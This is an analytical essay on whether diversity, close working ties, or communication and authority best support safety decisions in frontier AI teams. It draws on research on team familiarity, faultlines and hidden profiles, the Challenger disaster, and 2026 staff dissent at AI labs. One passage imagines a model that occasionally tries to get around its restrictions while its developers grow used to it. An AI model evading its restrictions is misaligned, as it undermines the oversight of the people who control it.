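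Thompson explained the theorem with a die. Each face stands for one of six agents, and each throw produces a copy of the agent on that face. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce at least one copy of every agent, and by assumption all six together always find the best solution. Ten thousand throws will produce far more than fifty copies of the best agent, so the "best fifty" from those throws are all copies of that one agent, which by assumption sometimes fails. Unsurprisingly, the full set of agents beats copies of one of its members. Thompson concluded that the theorem has no bearing on hiring, because an employer can't hire fifty clones of the same candidate.

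The simulation doesn't depend on clones, but Thompson thought it showed the benefits of randomness. She repeated it and got the same result. She then assembled groups with the highest possible diversity scores, and they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. If diversity had caused the improvement, she argued, those groups should have done best.

Two philosophical papers defended Hong and Page. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called Thompson's mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant", though he thought her point about randomisation was valuable. He dismissed the counterexample, saying a tie-breaking rule could fix it. Romaniega replied that such a rule would only choose between the two middling solutions and would never lead to the best one. The theorem does hold if some agent can always find a strictly better solution, but Romaniega pointed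 out that this assumption makes the conclusion even more obvious.

Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, had a better answer to the point about randomness. He argued that diversity does explain the result, and that the failure of Thompson's argument shows the need for a clearer measure of diversity. The simulation's diversity score is a poor measure because it compares two rules position by position, so (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) count as completely different. Yet agents using those rules check the same three distances and get stuck at the same points, so neither can make progress where the other is stuck. Thompson's highest-scoring groups may have contained a good deal of this redundancy.

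Romaniega also showed that the result depends heavily on the assumption that no member makes a solution worse. He let one member of a varied group worsen a single solution, and let a disagreement between two members end the search. The able group then always found the best solution, while the varied group sometimes didn't. But the members of his able group also differed from each other, since someone could always improve on a solution where the others were stuck.

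The critics have the better case on what the theorem proves, and the simulation is too artificial to show how a company should hire. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated Hong and Page's models, concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models don't provide reliable evidence of when. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson draws from them the modest lesson that choosing the best individuals doesn't automatically produce the best team. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) goes further, citing the theorem as proof that diverse groups can be expected to outperform expert ones and extending the argument to groups of AI agents.

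In slides on when diversity pays off, Page (2021) quotes a result by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Maithra Raghu, who found that for some kinds of team performance, no test of individuals can produce near-optimal teams. A frontier AI company that hires everyone by the same coding test could therefore end up with a worse team than it might have had, even if the test measures coding perfectly.

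None of this is directly about demographic diversity. Hong and Page modelled differences in how people represent and search a problem, and warned that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and less trust. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* cautions that mixing up different concepts of diversity leads to unjustified inferences. Nationality or gender may affect what a person notices, but a company can't infer ρ from either.

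### From varied knowledge to better decisions

Hong and Page acknowledged that their model leaves out communication and learning. They suggested that firms might hire people who see problems in similar terms but search for solutions in different ways, since they would understand one another more easily. In a frontier AI team, this could mean hiring a biologist who knows enough machine learning to follow the engineers' discussions.

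The psychology paper *Work group diversity and group performance* (van Knippenberg, De Dreu and Homan, 2004) proposes the categorization-elaboration model to explain why studies of diversity and performance had given inconsistent results. In this model, diversity improves performance only through information elaboration, which means that members exchange, discuss and combine what they know before deciding. People also sort their colleagues into "us" and "them", and the resulting bias can disrupt elaboration.

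When a biologist suspects that a test left out the hardest laboratory step, her expertise helps the team only if she says so, the engineers ask what her doubt implies for the result, and someone uses the answer to improve the test. A faultline between her and the engineers makes this less likely, because they may treat her doubt as an outsider's complaint and never discuss the protocol.

Van Knippenberg, De Dreu and Homan assumed that every dimension of diversity can have both good and bad effects. They rejected the idea that differences in knowledge always help and demographic differences always cause friction. Biologists and engineers can become rival camps, and a colleague from another country may know how people there will misuse a product. Van Knippenberg (2007) added that how members understand their group's diversity also matters. A team that expects to learn from its biologists will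 presumably ask them more questions.

The model could explain why studies disagree, since the same mix of people could do well if they discuss what they know and badly if they split into camps. But researchers could also use it to explain almost any result if they looked for elaboration only after seeing how a team had performed, so a fair test has to measure elaboration separately from performance. Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, can at least show how varied teams do on average. To test the model in a frontier company, researchers would need to record what the biologist knew before the meeting, whether she said it, and whether the final test reflected it.

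## The case for shared backgrounds and close working ties

A biologist who doubts a safety test will find it easier to say so to engineers she has worked with for two years than to strangers. They can tell her passing worries from her serious ones, and she knows which of them could change the test. People who favour small, close-knit teams think this ease of communication matters more than a wide range of backgrounds, because knowledge is of little use if colleagues can't share it.

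The argument for shared backgrounds and close ties applies fairly well to frontier AI. Written instructions soon go out of date, and a misunderstanding during a large training run can waste a lot of money. A small group of people who share a vocabulary and trust each other's judgement can change a plan in a short conversation.

Most of the supporting evidence from inside AI companies is second-hand. Lambert's advice to keep the core modelling team small rests on off-the-record conversations, so outsiders can't check it against the results of particular teams. DeepSeek's apparently stable core team is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it. The more systematic evidence comes from research on software services and electronics, and from psychology experiments.

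A related idea is to hire people who share the team's mission. If everyone agrees that a dangerous model should be delayed, they can spend their time working out whether a particular model is dangerous. But agreeing on the mission doesn't teach anyone how to fix a training run, and research on working ties mostly doesn't measure shared beliefs.

### Coordination and team size

In a team of n people, each person can pair up with n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of possible pairs is:

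n(n − 1)/2

A team of fifty has five times as many people as a team of ten, but about 27 times as many pairs of colleagues (1,225 compared with 45). If everyone spent ten minutes a week talking to each colleague separately, these conversations would take each person an hour and a half in the smaller team and more than eight hours in the larger one.

Fifty people form 1,225 pairs, too many for any sensible company to try to keep in touch. It might instead split them into five groups of ten, which leaves 225 pairs inside the groups and 1,000 between them. If one person from each group kept in touch with one person from each of the others, the company would need only ten ties between groups, or 235 in all. This takes much less work, but everything that two groups learn from each other now goes through a single pair of people.

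A team of ten also has less room for specialists. If it included a virologist, a security engineer and a lawyer, it would probably have too few people left to train the model. Small teams therefore depend on their links to other groups, and how strong those links need to be depends on what knowledge the groups have to share.

### Passing on tacit knowledge

*The search-transfer problem* (Hansen, 1999) examined how close the ties between divisions were and how long projects took, using 120 new-product development projects in 41 divisions of a large electronics company. Hansen argued that weak ties help a project team find useful knowledge elsewhere in the company but make complicated knowledge harder to transfer.

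He hypothesized that weak ties would shorten projects when the knowledge was codified (written down) and independent (usable without understanding the system it came from), and lengthen them when it was neither. The results supported both predictions. The advantage of weak ties over strong ones shrank and then reversed as the knowledge became harder to write down.

The best argument for strong ties is that a lot of what frontier AI staff know is probably hard to pass on without them. A post-training engineer can get a list of the datasets used in pretraining from someone she met once. But to learn to read a training curve as the pretraining group does, she probably needs someone who will sit with her through several runs and put up with basic questions.

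Hansen also gives companies a reason to keep their weak ties. A close-knit group may hear the same news from the same few people and spend a month on a problem that another group has already solved. He studied ties between divisions of an electronics company and measured speed, so his evidence applies to frontier AI only by analogy and doesn't directly show whether a team catches hazards.

A company can also share knowledge by moving the person who has it. Tuck School of Business' *The Nuances of Knowledge Transfer* describes a study of engineers who transferred between units, some of which used innovative technologies. The researchers were surprised to find that transfers and innovative technology together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. When they split the sample, they found this only in units that already knew the technology. In units adopting it for the first time,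 the combined effect was larger. Helfat, one of the researchers, attributed this to people's tacit knowledge of how to make a technology work.

If the same holds in AI, a group trying an unfamiliar training method would gain more from borrowing someone who has used it than would a group that already knows the method well. Frontier teams often take up new methods, so they may be unusually good candidates for such transfers.

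### Knowing whom to ask

The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed the idea of transactive memory in 1985, and researchers first studied it in couples and families. One partner might remember when the car needs servicing, while the other remembers the children's allergies. Each can use the other's knowledge by remembering only who knows what.

Groups build this memory in three steps. First, members learn who is good at what, perhaps by talking about past projects. They then pass new information to the person who covers that subject, who stores it for everyone. When someone needs it later, they go straight to that person, or to someone likely to know who that person is.

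Suppose that only one of an engineer's 49 colleagues can explain an odd network log. If she asked them one by one in random order, she would need to ask 25 of them on average. If she knew which group of five to try, she would need to ask three. In practice, colleagues would refer her to people more likely to know, so 25 is too high, but each referral still takes time and she may give up before she reaches the right person. In safety work, giving up could mean that nobody investigates the log.

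Kyle Lewis, a management researcher, developed the most widely used measure of transactive memory in teams. It measures whether members specialise, trust each other's expertise and coordinate smoothly. These are effects of transactive memory more than the memory itself, and a team could also coordinate smoothly because it has a good manager. Lewis also found that teams who talked more face to face while planning had stronger transactive memory when they carried out the plan.

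Experiments give better evidence about causes. Diane Liang and colleagues (1995) trained some groups together and gave the members of other groups the same training separately. The groups that trained together remembered more about the task and made fewer mistakes. Some of the researchers later gave separately trained groups a team-building exercise, but those groups still did worse, so getting to know each other socially apparently did not make up for learning the work separately.

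An experiment by Moreland and Myaskovsky (2000) complicates the case for close ties. The researchers told group members how their colleagues ranked on the relevant skills, without letting them talk first. This improved the groups' transactive memory and performance. A company might therefore get some of the benefits of familiarity from an accurate directory of staff skills.

A directory of who knows what would be harder to write for a frontier AI team than for an experimental group with one well-defined task. It would have to list who understands obscure parts of the data pipeline, and someone would have to update it whenever the pipeline changed. People who work together learn this without trying. But a team that relies on memory alone is more exposed when people leave, because the person everyone remembers to ask may now work for a competitor.

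### Familiarity in software teams

The best-known data on team familiarity come from Wipro, an Indian software services company. *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance* (Huckman, Staats and Upton, 2009) measured the average number of times each pair of team members had previously worked together. More familiar teams performed better. Years in a particular role also went with better performance, but years at the firm had no consistent relationship with it.

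A team of four, for example, has six pairs. If three of those pairs have worked together on two projects each and the other three have never met, the average is 1 shared project per pair. Three more shared projects would raise the average to 1.5, an increase of 50%.

In *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact*, Huckman and Staats (2013) report results for 1,004 projects and 11,376 employees. They measured familiarity by team members' shared work over the previous three years. A 50% increase in familiarity went with 19% fewer defects and 30% smaller deviations from budget. Familiarity also predicted performance better than the individual experience of team members or project managers did.

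These results support close ties much more than shared backgrounds. Graduates of the same course may never have met, so a company that wants familiar teams would do better to reunite staff who have already worked together, whatever they studied, than to hire from one university.

The results are also correlations. If managers keep successful teams together and break up unsuccessful ones, familiar teams will do better even if familiarity has no effect. The individual experience figures make it less likely that familiar teams did better because their members were more experienced, but they don't rule out this selection by managers.

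Huckman and Staats mention two other limits. Much of the research covers work that is sophisticated but fairly routine, and creative teams may gain more from new members than from familiarity. People who work together for too long may also become stale. In a frontier AI team, the Wipro findings probably apply better to maintaining evaluation software or keeping a computing cluster running than to inventing a training method.

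A second study at Wipro, *Fluid Tasks and Fluid Teams* (Huckman and Staats, 2011), looked at projects whose requirements changed partway through, which seems closer to frontier AI work. It defined a person's experience as the customers they had worked for, and separated differences between members from the range of experience within each member. In a team of specialists who have each served a different customer, members differ a lot but each has a narrow range. If every member has served the same four customers, they differ little and each has a wide range.

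When requirements changed, teams with more generalists did better, and teams whose members differed more in experience did worse. In some cases, familiarity among members helped teams manage those differences. A frontier company might therefore get more out of a mixed team if each of its evaluators had spent a few months in post-training and the team stayed together long enough to learn to use its range of experience. The analogy is loose, because people who have served a bank and an airline differ much less than people who trained as a biologist and an engineer.

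*Unpacking Team Familiarity*, which used three years of software projects at a large Indian outsourcing firm, found that familiarity gained in the same location helped performance significantly more than familiarity gained at a distance. If that also holds for frontier AI teams, colleagues in different offices who message each other every day may still know each other less well than their message counts suggest.

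In a study of software teams, Datta (2017) found more defects in teams with more connections among their members. This may be because buggy software forces people to talk to colleagues they otherwise wouldn't. Teams had fewer defects when they had more clustering, meaning that two people who both dealt with a third were more likely to deal with each other. This fits the case for small groups in which everyone knows everyone.

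Evidence from aviation is more dramatic. Huckman and Staats cite a NASA study in which tired crews who knew each other made about half as many errors as rested crews who didn't. They also report that 73% of commercial aviation incidents happen on a crew's first day of flying together, but this is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all flights have first-day crews. If that share were also 73%, the first day would be no more dangerous than any other. Flying also has established procedures that everyone has practised, whereas frontier AI staff are often still working out theirs.

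### When differences line up

In 1998, Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan proposed the theory of faultlines, which concerns the dangers of difference rather than the benefits of closeness. To explain why research on diversity had produced such mixed results, they suggested that it matters how a team's differences line up.

Suppose a team of four engineers and four biologists is split equally between London and San Francisco. If all the engineers are in London, profession and location divide the team into the same two groups, and a disagreement about a test can easily become a dispute between the offices. If each office has two engineers and two biologists, everyone shares an office with people from the other profession and a profession with people in the other office. The team is equally diverse in both cases, but the faultline is much stronger in the first.

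Location alone can divide a team. Polzer, Crisp and Jarvenpaa (2006), in *Extending the Faultline Model to Geographically Dispersed Teams*, studied 45 teams of graduate students from 14 schools in ten countries. Geographic faultlines, or divisions between members in different places, increased conflict and reduced trust. These faultlines were stronger when a team had two equally large groups in different places, and when the members of each group shared a nationality.

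Existing loyalties can make differences within a team more harmful. *Factional groups* examined 71 management groups in joint ventures, whose members represented different parent organisations. Large demographic differences between the factions led to conflict and stopped members from working as one group, which in turn led to poor performance. An AI company that merges two research labs could face a similar problem if one lab's staff are mostly academics and the other's are mostly product engineers.

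*A meta-analytic integration of the faultlines literature* (Thatcher, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) combined 168 studies covering 24,953 teams. It distinguished dormant faultlines, which are potential splits created by how members' attributes line up, from activated ones, where members experience the team as split. Dormant faultlines were associated with more conflict but had no direct relationship with performance overall. Faultlines did harm when they were activated, which happened more readily when they followed demographic attributes.

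Dormant faultlines were associated with worse performance in teams other than boards and top management, and most frontier AI staff work in such teams. But once Thatcher and colleagues controlled for activation, dormant faultlines were associated with more information elaboration. A team split between biologists and engineers may therefore have more to discuss, as long as its members don't start to treat each other as rivals.

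Two of the researchers, Sherry Thatcher and Pankaj Patel, had retracted an earlier meta-analysis of the subject after finding errors they thought might affect its conclusions, according to Retraction Watch's *Doing the right thing*. The retraction is to their credit, and it is a good reason to ignore claims that rest on the earlier paper.

Faultline theory gives only limited support to hiring similar people, because a manager can also weaken a faultline by mixing professions within each office or spreading newcomers across different jobs.

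### Do close communities share blind spots?

Closeness may also raise ρ, the correlation between colleagues' errors, if they all learn from the same mentors and talk mainly to each other. A team can then be quick and friendly and have excellent transactive memory, with everyone knowing whom to ask about what, yet have nobody who knows about a particular hazard.

Critics call the whole field of AI safety research insular. Transformer's 2025 article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a community that built "its own parallel universe for knowledge creation", with its own training programmes, funding and ways of publishing. Many of the community's funders have strong ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its donations. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion of the field to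 how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

Self-publishing lets researchers share results quickly enough to keep up with new models. It also helps them avoid reviewers who don't accept the community's assumptions. Transformer suggests that AI safety researchers may be creating new problems as they solve academia's. This is plausible, but the existence of separate institutions doesn't show how many errors they cause.

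Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the gap between the AI safety and AI ethics research communities. They used "safety" for work on problems such as loss of control and deceptive models, and "ethics" for work on bias, accountability and other present harms. From 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on these subjects. Only 609 of those, or 9.5%, matched keywords from both fields.

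They then mapped which researchers had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the sample. Of the co-author ties, 83.1% were between people in the same community. If safety and ethics researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to field, roughly half the ties would have been within the same community.

The 83.1% should be read with care, because 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network had used keywords from both fields and so counted as mixed. Roytburg and Miller also give figures of 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The three percentages fit together exactly if the calculation had only two groups, since a tie between the groups lowers both groups' figures but is counted only once in the total. The mixed authors therefore seem to have been left out or assigned to one side. Leaving them out would make the divide look sharper than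 it is, because they are the people most likely to work across it.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this concentration arises because a few authors have very many co-authors, whatever they write about. Better evidence of separation is that only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

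These findings don't measure the teams inside frontier companies. The sample excludes preprints and companies' technical reports, where a good deal of frontier safety work appears, and co-authorship misses people who talk every day but never write a paper together. The findings do suggest that a company that recruits its testers through one community's networks will meet few people from the other community. Such a team might be good at getting a model to help with an attack, a typical safety test, but never check whether the model treats some groups of users worse than others.

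The two communities also have real disagreements. Some ethics researchers think that work on existential risk takes money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Some engineers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to use in training a model. More joint papers wouldn't settle these arguments, but people who work together might learn which ones rest on misunderstandings. Roytburg and Miller suggest shared benchmarks that would require a model to both resist misuse and treat groups fairly.

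Defenders of a separate safety community have a good reply to the charge of insularity. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Researchers who needed the approval of mainstream reviewers and funders might never have started working on it. In their own groups, safety researchers could develop ideas that outsiders thought too strange to support, without having to defend the whole subject in every paper.

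They could also move faster. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, described the attitude of someone who expects a sudden leap in AI within two years: "We can't be standing around writing." Hilton also said he had been relatively well insulated from OpenAI's commercial work and that people there still had room for research without an obvious commercial use, though he thought this would probably be different now. His account is one of the few from inside a frontier company, and it supports protecting a research group from commercial pressure more than hiring people who think alike.

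The reply justifies a separate community in the field's early years better than it justifies keeping one now. Saphra now calls safety "a super, super hot topic" among students, so researchers no longer depend on a sympathetic circle for colleagues. Even in the early years, the field relied on established academics such as Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell to carry its ideas to mainstream researchers. A close-knit team could still work together day to day and ask a sceptical outsider to look for what it has missed, if the company lets that outsider see enough of the work.

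## The case that communication and authority matter more than composition

A sceptical outsider, like any employee, can help only if she says what she has found and someone acts on it. A frontier AI team could have a virologist, members of a dozen nationalities and excellent working relationships and still release a dangerous model, because the virologist kept quiet or because the person who approved the release had reasons to go ahead anyway.

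Communication and authority are different explanations, though people often combine them. If communication matters most, safety depends on whether people say what they know and pass it on, so a company should work on its meetings, handovers and reporting channels. If authority matters most, knowledge changes little when incentives and the people in charge favour going ahead, and better meetings would mostly leave decision-makers better informed but still making bad decisions. Both views treat team composition as secondary. The careful evidence for the first comes from psychology experiments and hospitals, and the best-known case for the second comes from a space agency. Frontier AI staff have recently added their own testimony, much of it anonymous.

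### Facts that only one person knows

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, gave an example that carries over easily to a release decision. Suppose that there are seven equally good reasons to delay a model (D1 to D7) and four to release it (R1 to R4), and that three people know the following:

| | Reasons to delay | Reasons to release |
|---|---|---|
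| Biologist | D1, D2, D3 | R1, R2, R3, R4 |
| Engineer | D1, D4, D5 | R1, R2, R3, R4 |
| Security specialist | D1, D6, D7 | R1, R2, R3, R4 |
| All three together | seven | four |

Each of them counts four reasons to release and three to delay, so all three arrive at the meeting in favour of release. They will see that delay is the better choice only if they pool their private reasons. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

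Stasser and Titus expected groups to do badly here, partly because a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any reason she knows, a reason known to all three will come up about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), but a private one only 30% of the time. On average, 2.6 reasons to release and 2.5 to delay will come up in the meeting. Each member will leave knowing four reasons to release and about 4.2 to delay, which is nearly a tie. People also tend to bring up facts that support what they already favour, and that could easily lead the group to choose release.

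In the experiment, students read about three invented candidates for student body president and then chose one in groups of four. Candidate A had eight good points, and B and C had four each. In 18 groups, every member read everything, and 83% of these groups chose A. In the other 38, each member saw all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, although the group together had every fact. Only 18% of those groups chose A, even though Stasser and Titus had warned everyone that others in their group might have different information.

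Discussion sometimes made the groups' judgments worse. In groups whose information favoured B, support for B rose from 61% to 75% after discussion, while support for A fell from 25% to 20%. Stasser and Titus had hoped that groups split between B and C would argue more and so discover A's merits, but those groups did no better. Seven groups with divided information chose A, and all seven started with at least two members who already preferred it, so a lone biologist with a good objection may need an ally.

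A team can fail to use what its members know even when they have a reason to care about the decision and no motive to ignore information. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which members were given the same preferences and paid to pursue a common purpose, and most groups still chose the worse option.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 hidden-profile studies in a meta-analysis. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on groups of AI agents, summarizes their finding that groups discussed common facts much more than unique ones. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) cites their other main finding, that groups with hidden profiles were eight times less likely to reach the right decision than groups whose members all had full information. This is probably a ratio of odds, as is usual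 in meta-analyses. If 80% of fully informed groups chose correctly, their odds would be 4 to 1. An eighth of that is 1 to 2, so groups with hidden profiles would have a 33% chance of choosing correctly, rather than the 10% that comes from dividing 80% by eight.

Varied knowledge is still useful, since three biologists who all knew only D1, D2 and D3 could never find out that delay was better. Experimenters also arrange the facts so that everyone starts out favoring the wrong choice. In many real decisions, the private facts support the same choice as the common ones, and a group that shares very little will still choose correctly. Nobody knows how often private and common facts conflict in release decisions.

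### When the facts are on the table

Getting people to share more information doesn't necessarily improve the group's decision. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 281 groups of five each chose a city for a sporting event. Some groups had an AI facilitator that had no information about the cities but asked quiet members to contribute and tracked the pros and cons. Every member added at least one new fact in 61% of these groups, compared with 39% of groups without a facilitator. Groups with the facilitator also mentioned, on average, about three more of the 30 available facts.

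But only 23% of the AI-assisted groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of the groups that had no help, a difference that could easily be chance. If the AI-assisted groups had counted the good and bad points their own members mentioned, 63% would have chosen correctly. Their choices depended almost twice as strongly on what they heard about the city that first looked best as on what they heard about the better one. A count is a crude standard, since a group might reasonably care more about transport than about humidity. Still, much of the problem seems to lie in how the groups used information after members had shared it.

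Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had more success in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. In a hiring task with 138 groups of three, AI facilitation raised the share of correct decisions from 32.6% to 56.5%. Their facilitator also summarised the discussion, nudged quiet members, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. Whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately made no difference to accuracy.

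The devil's advocate could explain the better result, but so could other differences between the two experiments. Córdova and colleagues used a newer model and told participants exactly how to recognise the best candidate. They also counted a decision as correct only if all three members voted for that candidate, and the assisted groups were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may therefore come from greater agreement rather than better understanding. Groups with private assistants mentioned only slightly more private facts about the best candidate than unaided groups did (1.9 against 1.7), yet they decided just as well as the groups with a public facilitator, which mentioned 2.3.

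A frontier AI company could easily copy the useful parts, for instance by having one person tally the reasons for and against a release and another argue for delay. The evidence comes from short online chats between strangers, so it is hard to guess how much this would help. Colleagues who have worked together for years may know whom to ask, but they also have reputations to protect.

### Admitting a doubt

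Amy Edmondson's work on psychological safety deals with this last problem. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she studied medication errors in eight hospital units. Units with better leadership and working relationships had higher recorded error rates, although she had expected them to make fewer errors.

Edmondson suspected that the good teams recorded more mistakes because they were more willing to talk about them, not because they made more. A research assistant who didn't know the error rates then visited the units, and his descriptions were consistent with this. Nurses discussed mistakes openly in the units with high recorded rates, while in some of the others they expected trouble if they admitted them.

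Suppose one unit makes 20 errors and reports 15, while another makes 30 and reports six. The first unit will look more than twice as dangerous, and if a manager punishes it for its record, it will soon report very little too. Edmondson had only eight units, and since nobody knew the true error rates, she couldn't be certain how much of the difference between them came from reporting. Her later study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), was also correlational. It found that members of psychologically safer teams were more likely to ask for help, discuss errors and seek feedback, and that teams that did these things performed better.

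At the workshop recorded by the National Academies, Edmondson said the reasons people keep quiet about safety include oppressive hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative. A newly hired biologist among well-known machine-learning researchers could face all of these at once. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out at the same event that rewarding workers for being accident-free can discourage them from reporting accidents. A bonus for launching on time without a safety incident might also discourage reporting in an AI company.

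A staff survey may not reveal the problem. Sharika and colleagues gave groups a hidden-profile task, then asked members to complete Edmondson's psychological-safety questionnaire and others about how their group had worked. How closely members' heart rates had moved together during the discussion was a better predictor than these ratings of whether a group had decided correctly. The participants were strangers who had talked for at most 15 minutes, so their opinions of one another may not have meant much.

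### Passing it on

People can also leave something out even when they speak freely, as tired residents do when they hand over a ward full of patients at the end of a shift. The I-PASS handover programme gives doctors a fixed order to follow: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats back the main points.

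Starmer and colleagues tested the programme in nine North American children's hospitals (*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, 2014). They compared 10,740 admissions from before and after its introduction. Research nurses looked for errors in patients' records as well as in staff reports, so the count didn't depend only on staff admitting mistakes. Physicians who didn't know which period a case came from then classified what the nurses had found.

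| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events (harm caused by an error) | 4.7 | 3.3 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, and handovers took about as long as before. These are large improvements for a change that added no new kinds of experts to the ward.

But every hospital in the study adopted the programme, so there was no untreated group for comparison. Errors might have fallen anyway if the hospitals had improved their computer systems or if the earlier patients had been sicker, and doctors may be more careful when they know that researchers are watching. The hospitals started at different times, which makes a single outside cause less likely. Healthier patients in the later period probably don't explain the drop, because harm that doctors couldn't have prevented hardly changed. However, only six of the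 nine hospitals had a significant drop in errors. The programme also included workshops, observation and a publicity campaign, so nobody can say how much the fixed order contributed.

Frontier AI teams also have handovers, between training and evaluation staff and between the day and night staff who monitor a long training run. Asking the receiver to repeat the main worry would take very little effort. But doctors hand over the same kinds of information every day, whereas an evaluator may not know which detail about a new training method will matter.

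### When people know and go ahead

All of this assumes that the person in charge would act on better information. A simple calculation shows why that might be wrong. Let p be the chance that releasing a model now leads to an accident that a delay would prevent, L the loss that the accident would cause the company, and c what the delay would cost it. A company that cares only about its own money will delay when:

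p × L > c

Suppose that delaying a release would cost the company $50 million but prevent an accident that would do $1 billion of damage, of which the company would have to bear $200 million. The delay is worth it for society if the chance of an accident is above 5%, but for the company only if it is above 25%. If the safety team finds something alarming and everybody's estimate rises from 2% to 15%, the company releases the model anyway, even though everyone was told about the finding accurately. If a rival is about to launch and delay would cost $150 million, the chance of an accident would have to exceed 75% for the company to wait.

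Knowledge still matters in this example, since evidence that raised p enough would change the decision. But that evidence would have to be far stronger than if the company bore the whole loss, and safety evidence about a new model is rarely that strong.

Real organisations rarely make this calculation so deliberately. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in one of its booster rockets. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan showed that engineers had known about damage to these seals since 1981. The design wasn't supposed to allow any damage, but the engineers studied the first case, concluded that the seal had enough margin to be safe, and flew again. After the shuttle returned, they came to expect that level of damage, and they later accepted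 worse.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. No step required anyone to be reckless, because each slightly extended a judgement that experience seemed to have confirmed. An AI company might do something similar with a model that occasionally tries to get around its restrictions. If the company tolerated 20% more attempts with each release, by the tenth release after the first it would tolerate about six times as many, without anyone having approved a sixfold increase.

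On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's boosters advised against flying in the forecast cold. NASA managers challenged them to back this up. The company's managers then conferred, overruled the engineers and approved the launch. In effect, managers who had once had to show that the shuttle was safe to fly were asking the engineers to prove that it was unsafe.

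Vaughan thought that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and believed the risk was acceptable. She rejected the view that they knew the danger and chose the schedule anyway. In her account, years of budget and schedule pressure had a large effect by changing what people thought the evidence meant, and so what risk looked acceptable to them.

Much about the Challenger accident also supports the first view. According to the presidential commission that investigated it, the officials who made the final launch decision never heard that the engineers had objected. The engineers also didn't present their evidence well. All four earlier flights with seal temperatures of 63°F or below had shown damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. But the engineers didn't compare the damaged flights with the undamaged ones, so the pattern was hard to see. Better communication might have stopped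 the launch, even at an organisation under heavy pressure to fly.

Vaughan's study also covers only one disaster. Engineers on any complicated project accept some anomalies after investigating them, and they are usually right to do so. We would need to count the accepted anomalies that never hurt anyone to know how dangerous this habit is.

### Dissent at OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic over the risks of AI. A New York Times article reprinted by The Irish Times quoted a colleague's reaction in a staff group chat: "It's what we've all been saying." The article drew on accounts from a dozen employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, and six of its sources said that some workers were urging top executives to pause development. The Hugging Face break-in that July had already alarmed many of them.

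The same article described the pressures against slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares to the public. Chinese companies had competitive models and might overtake any American company that slowed down. The American companies also feared that agreeing on a pause among themselves would break antitrust law, according to two people familiar with the matter. Under these pressures, a chief executive could agree completely with a safety researcher's memo and still not want to be the only one to stop.

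*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

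The last two complaints differ. An executive who has lost touch might change course if someone explained the danger properly, as the first view holds, but another presentation won't change the mind of one who understands the danger and puts profit ahead of it. Employees usually can't tell which kind of executive they are dealing with, because in both cases they see only that the work continues.

In response, an OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security. Leaders at both companies had also conceded much of the staff's argument in September. Sam Altman had told OpenAI employees that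 the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published an essay saying that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models.

Anthropic's delay is the most informative of these replies, because a company that acts on a worry to its own disadvantage isn't simply overriding what its staff know. But it is only one example, chosen by the company, and a spokesperson has no reason to list the times Anthropic went ahead despite a worry. Altman's offer depended on what rivals did, which fits the second view fairly well.

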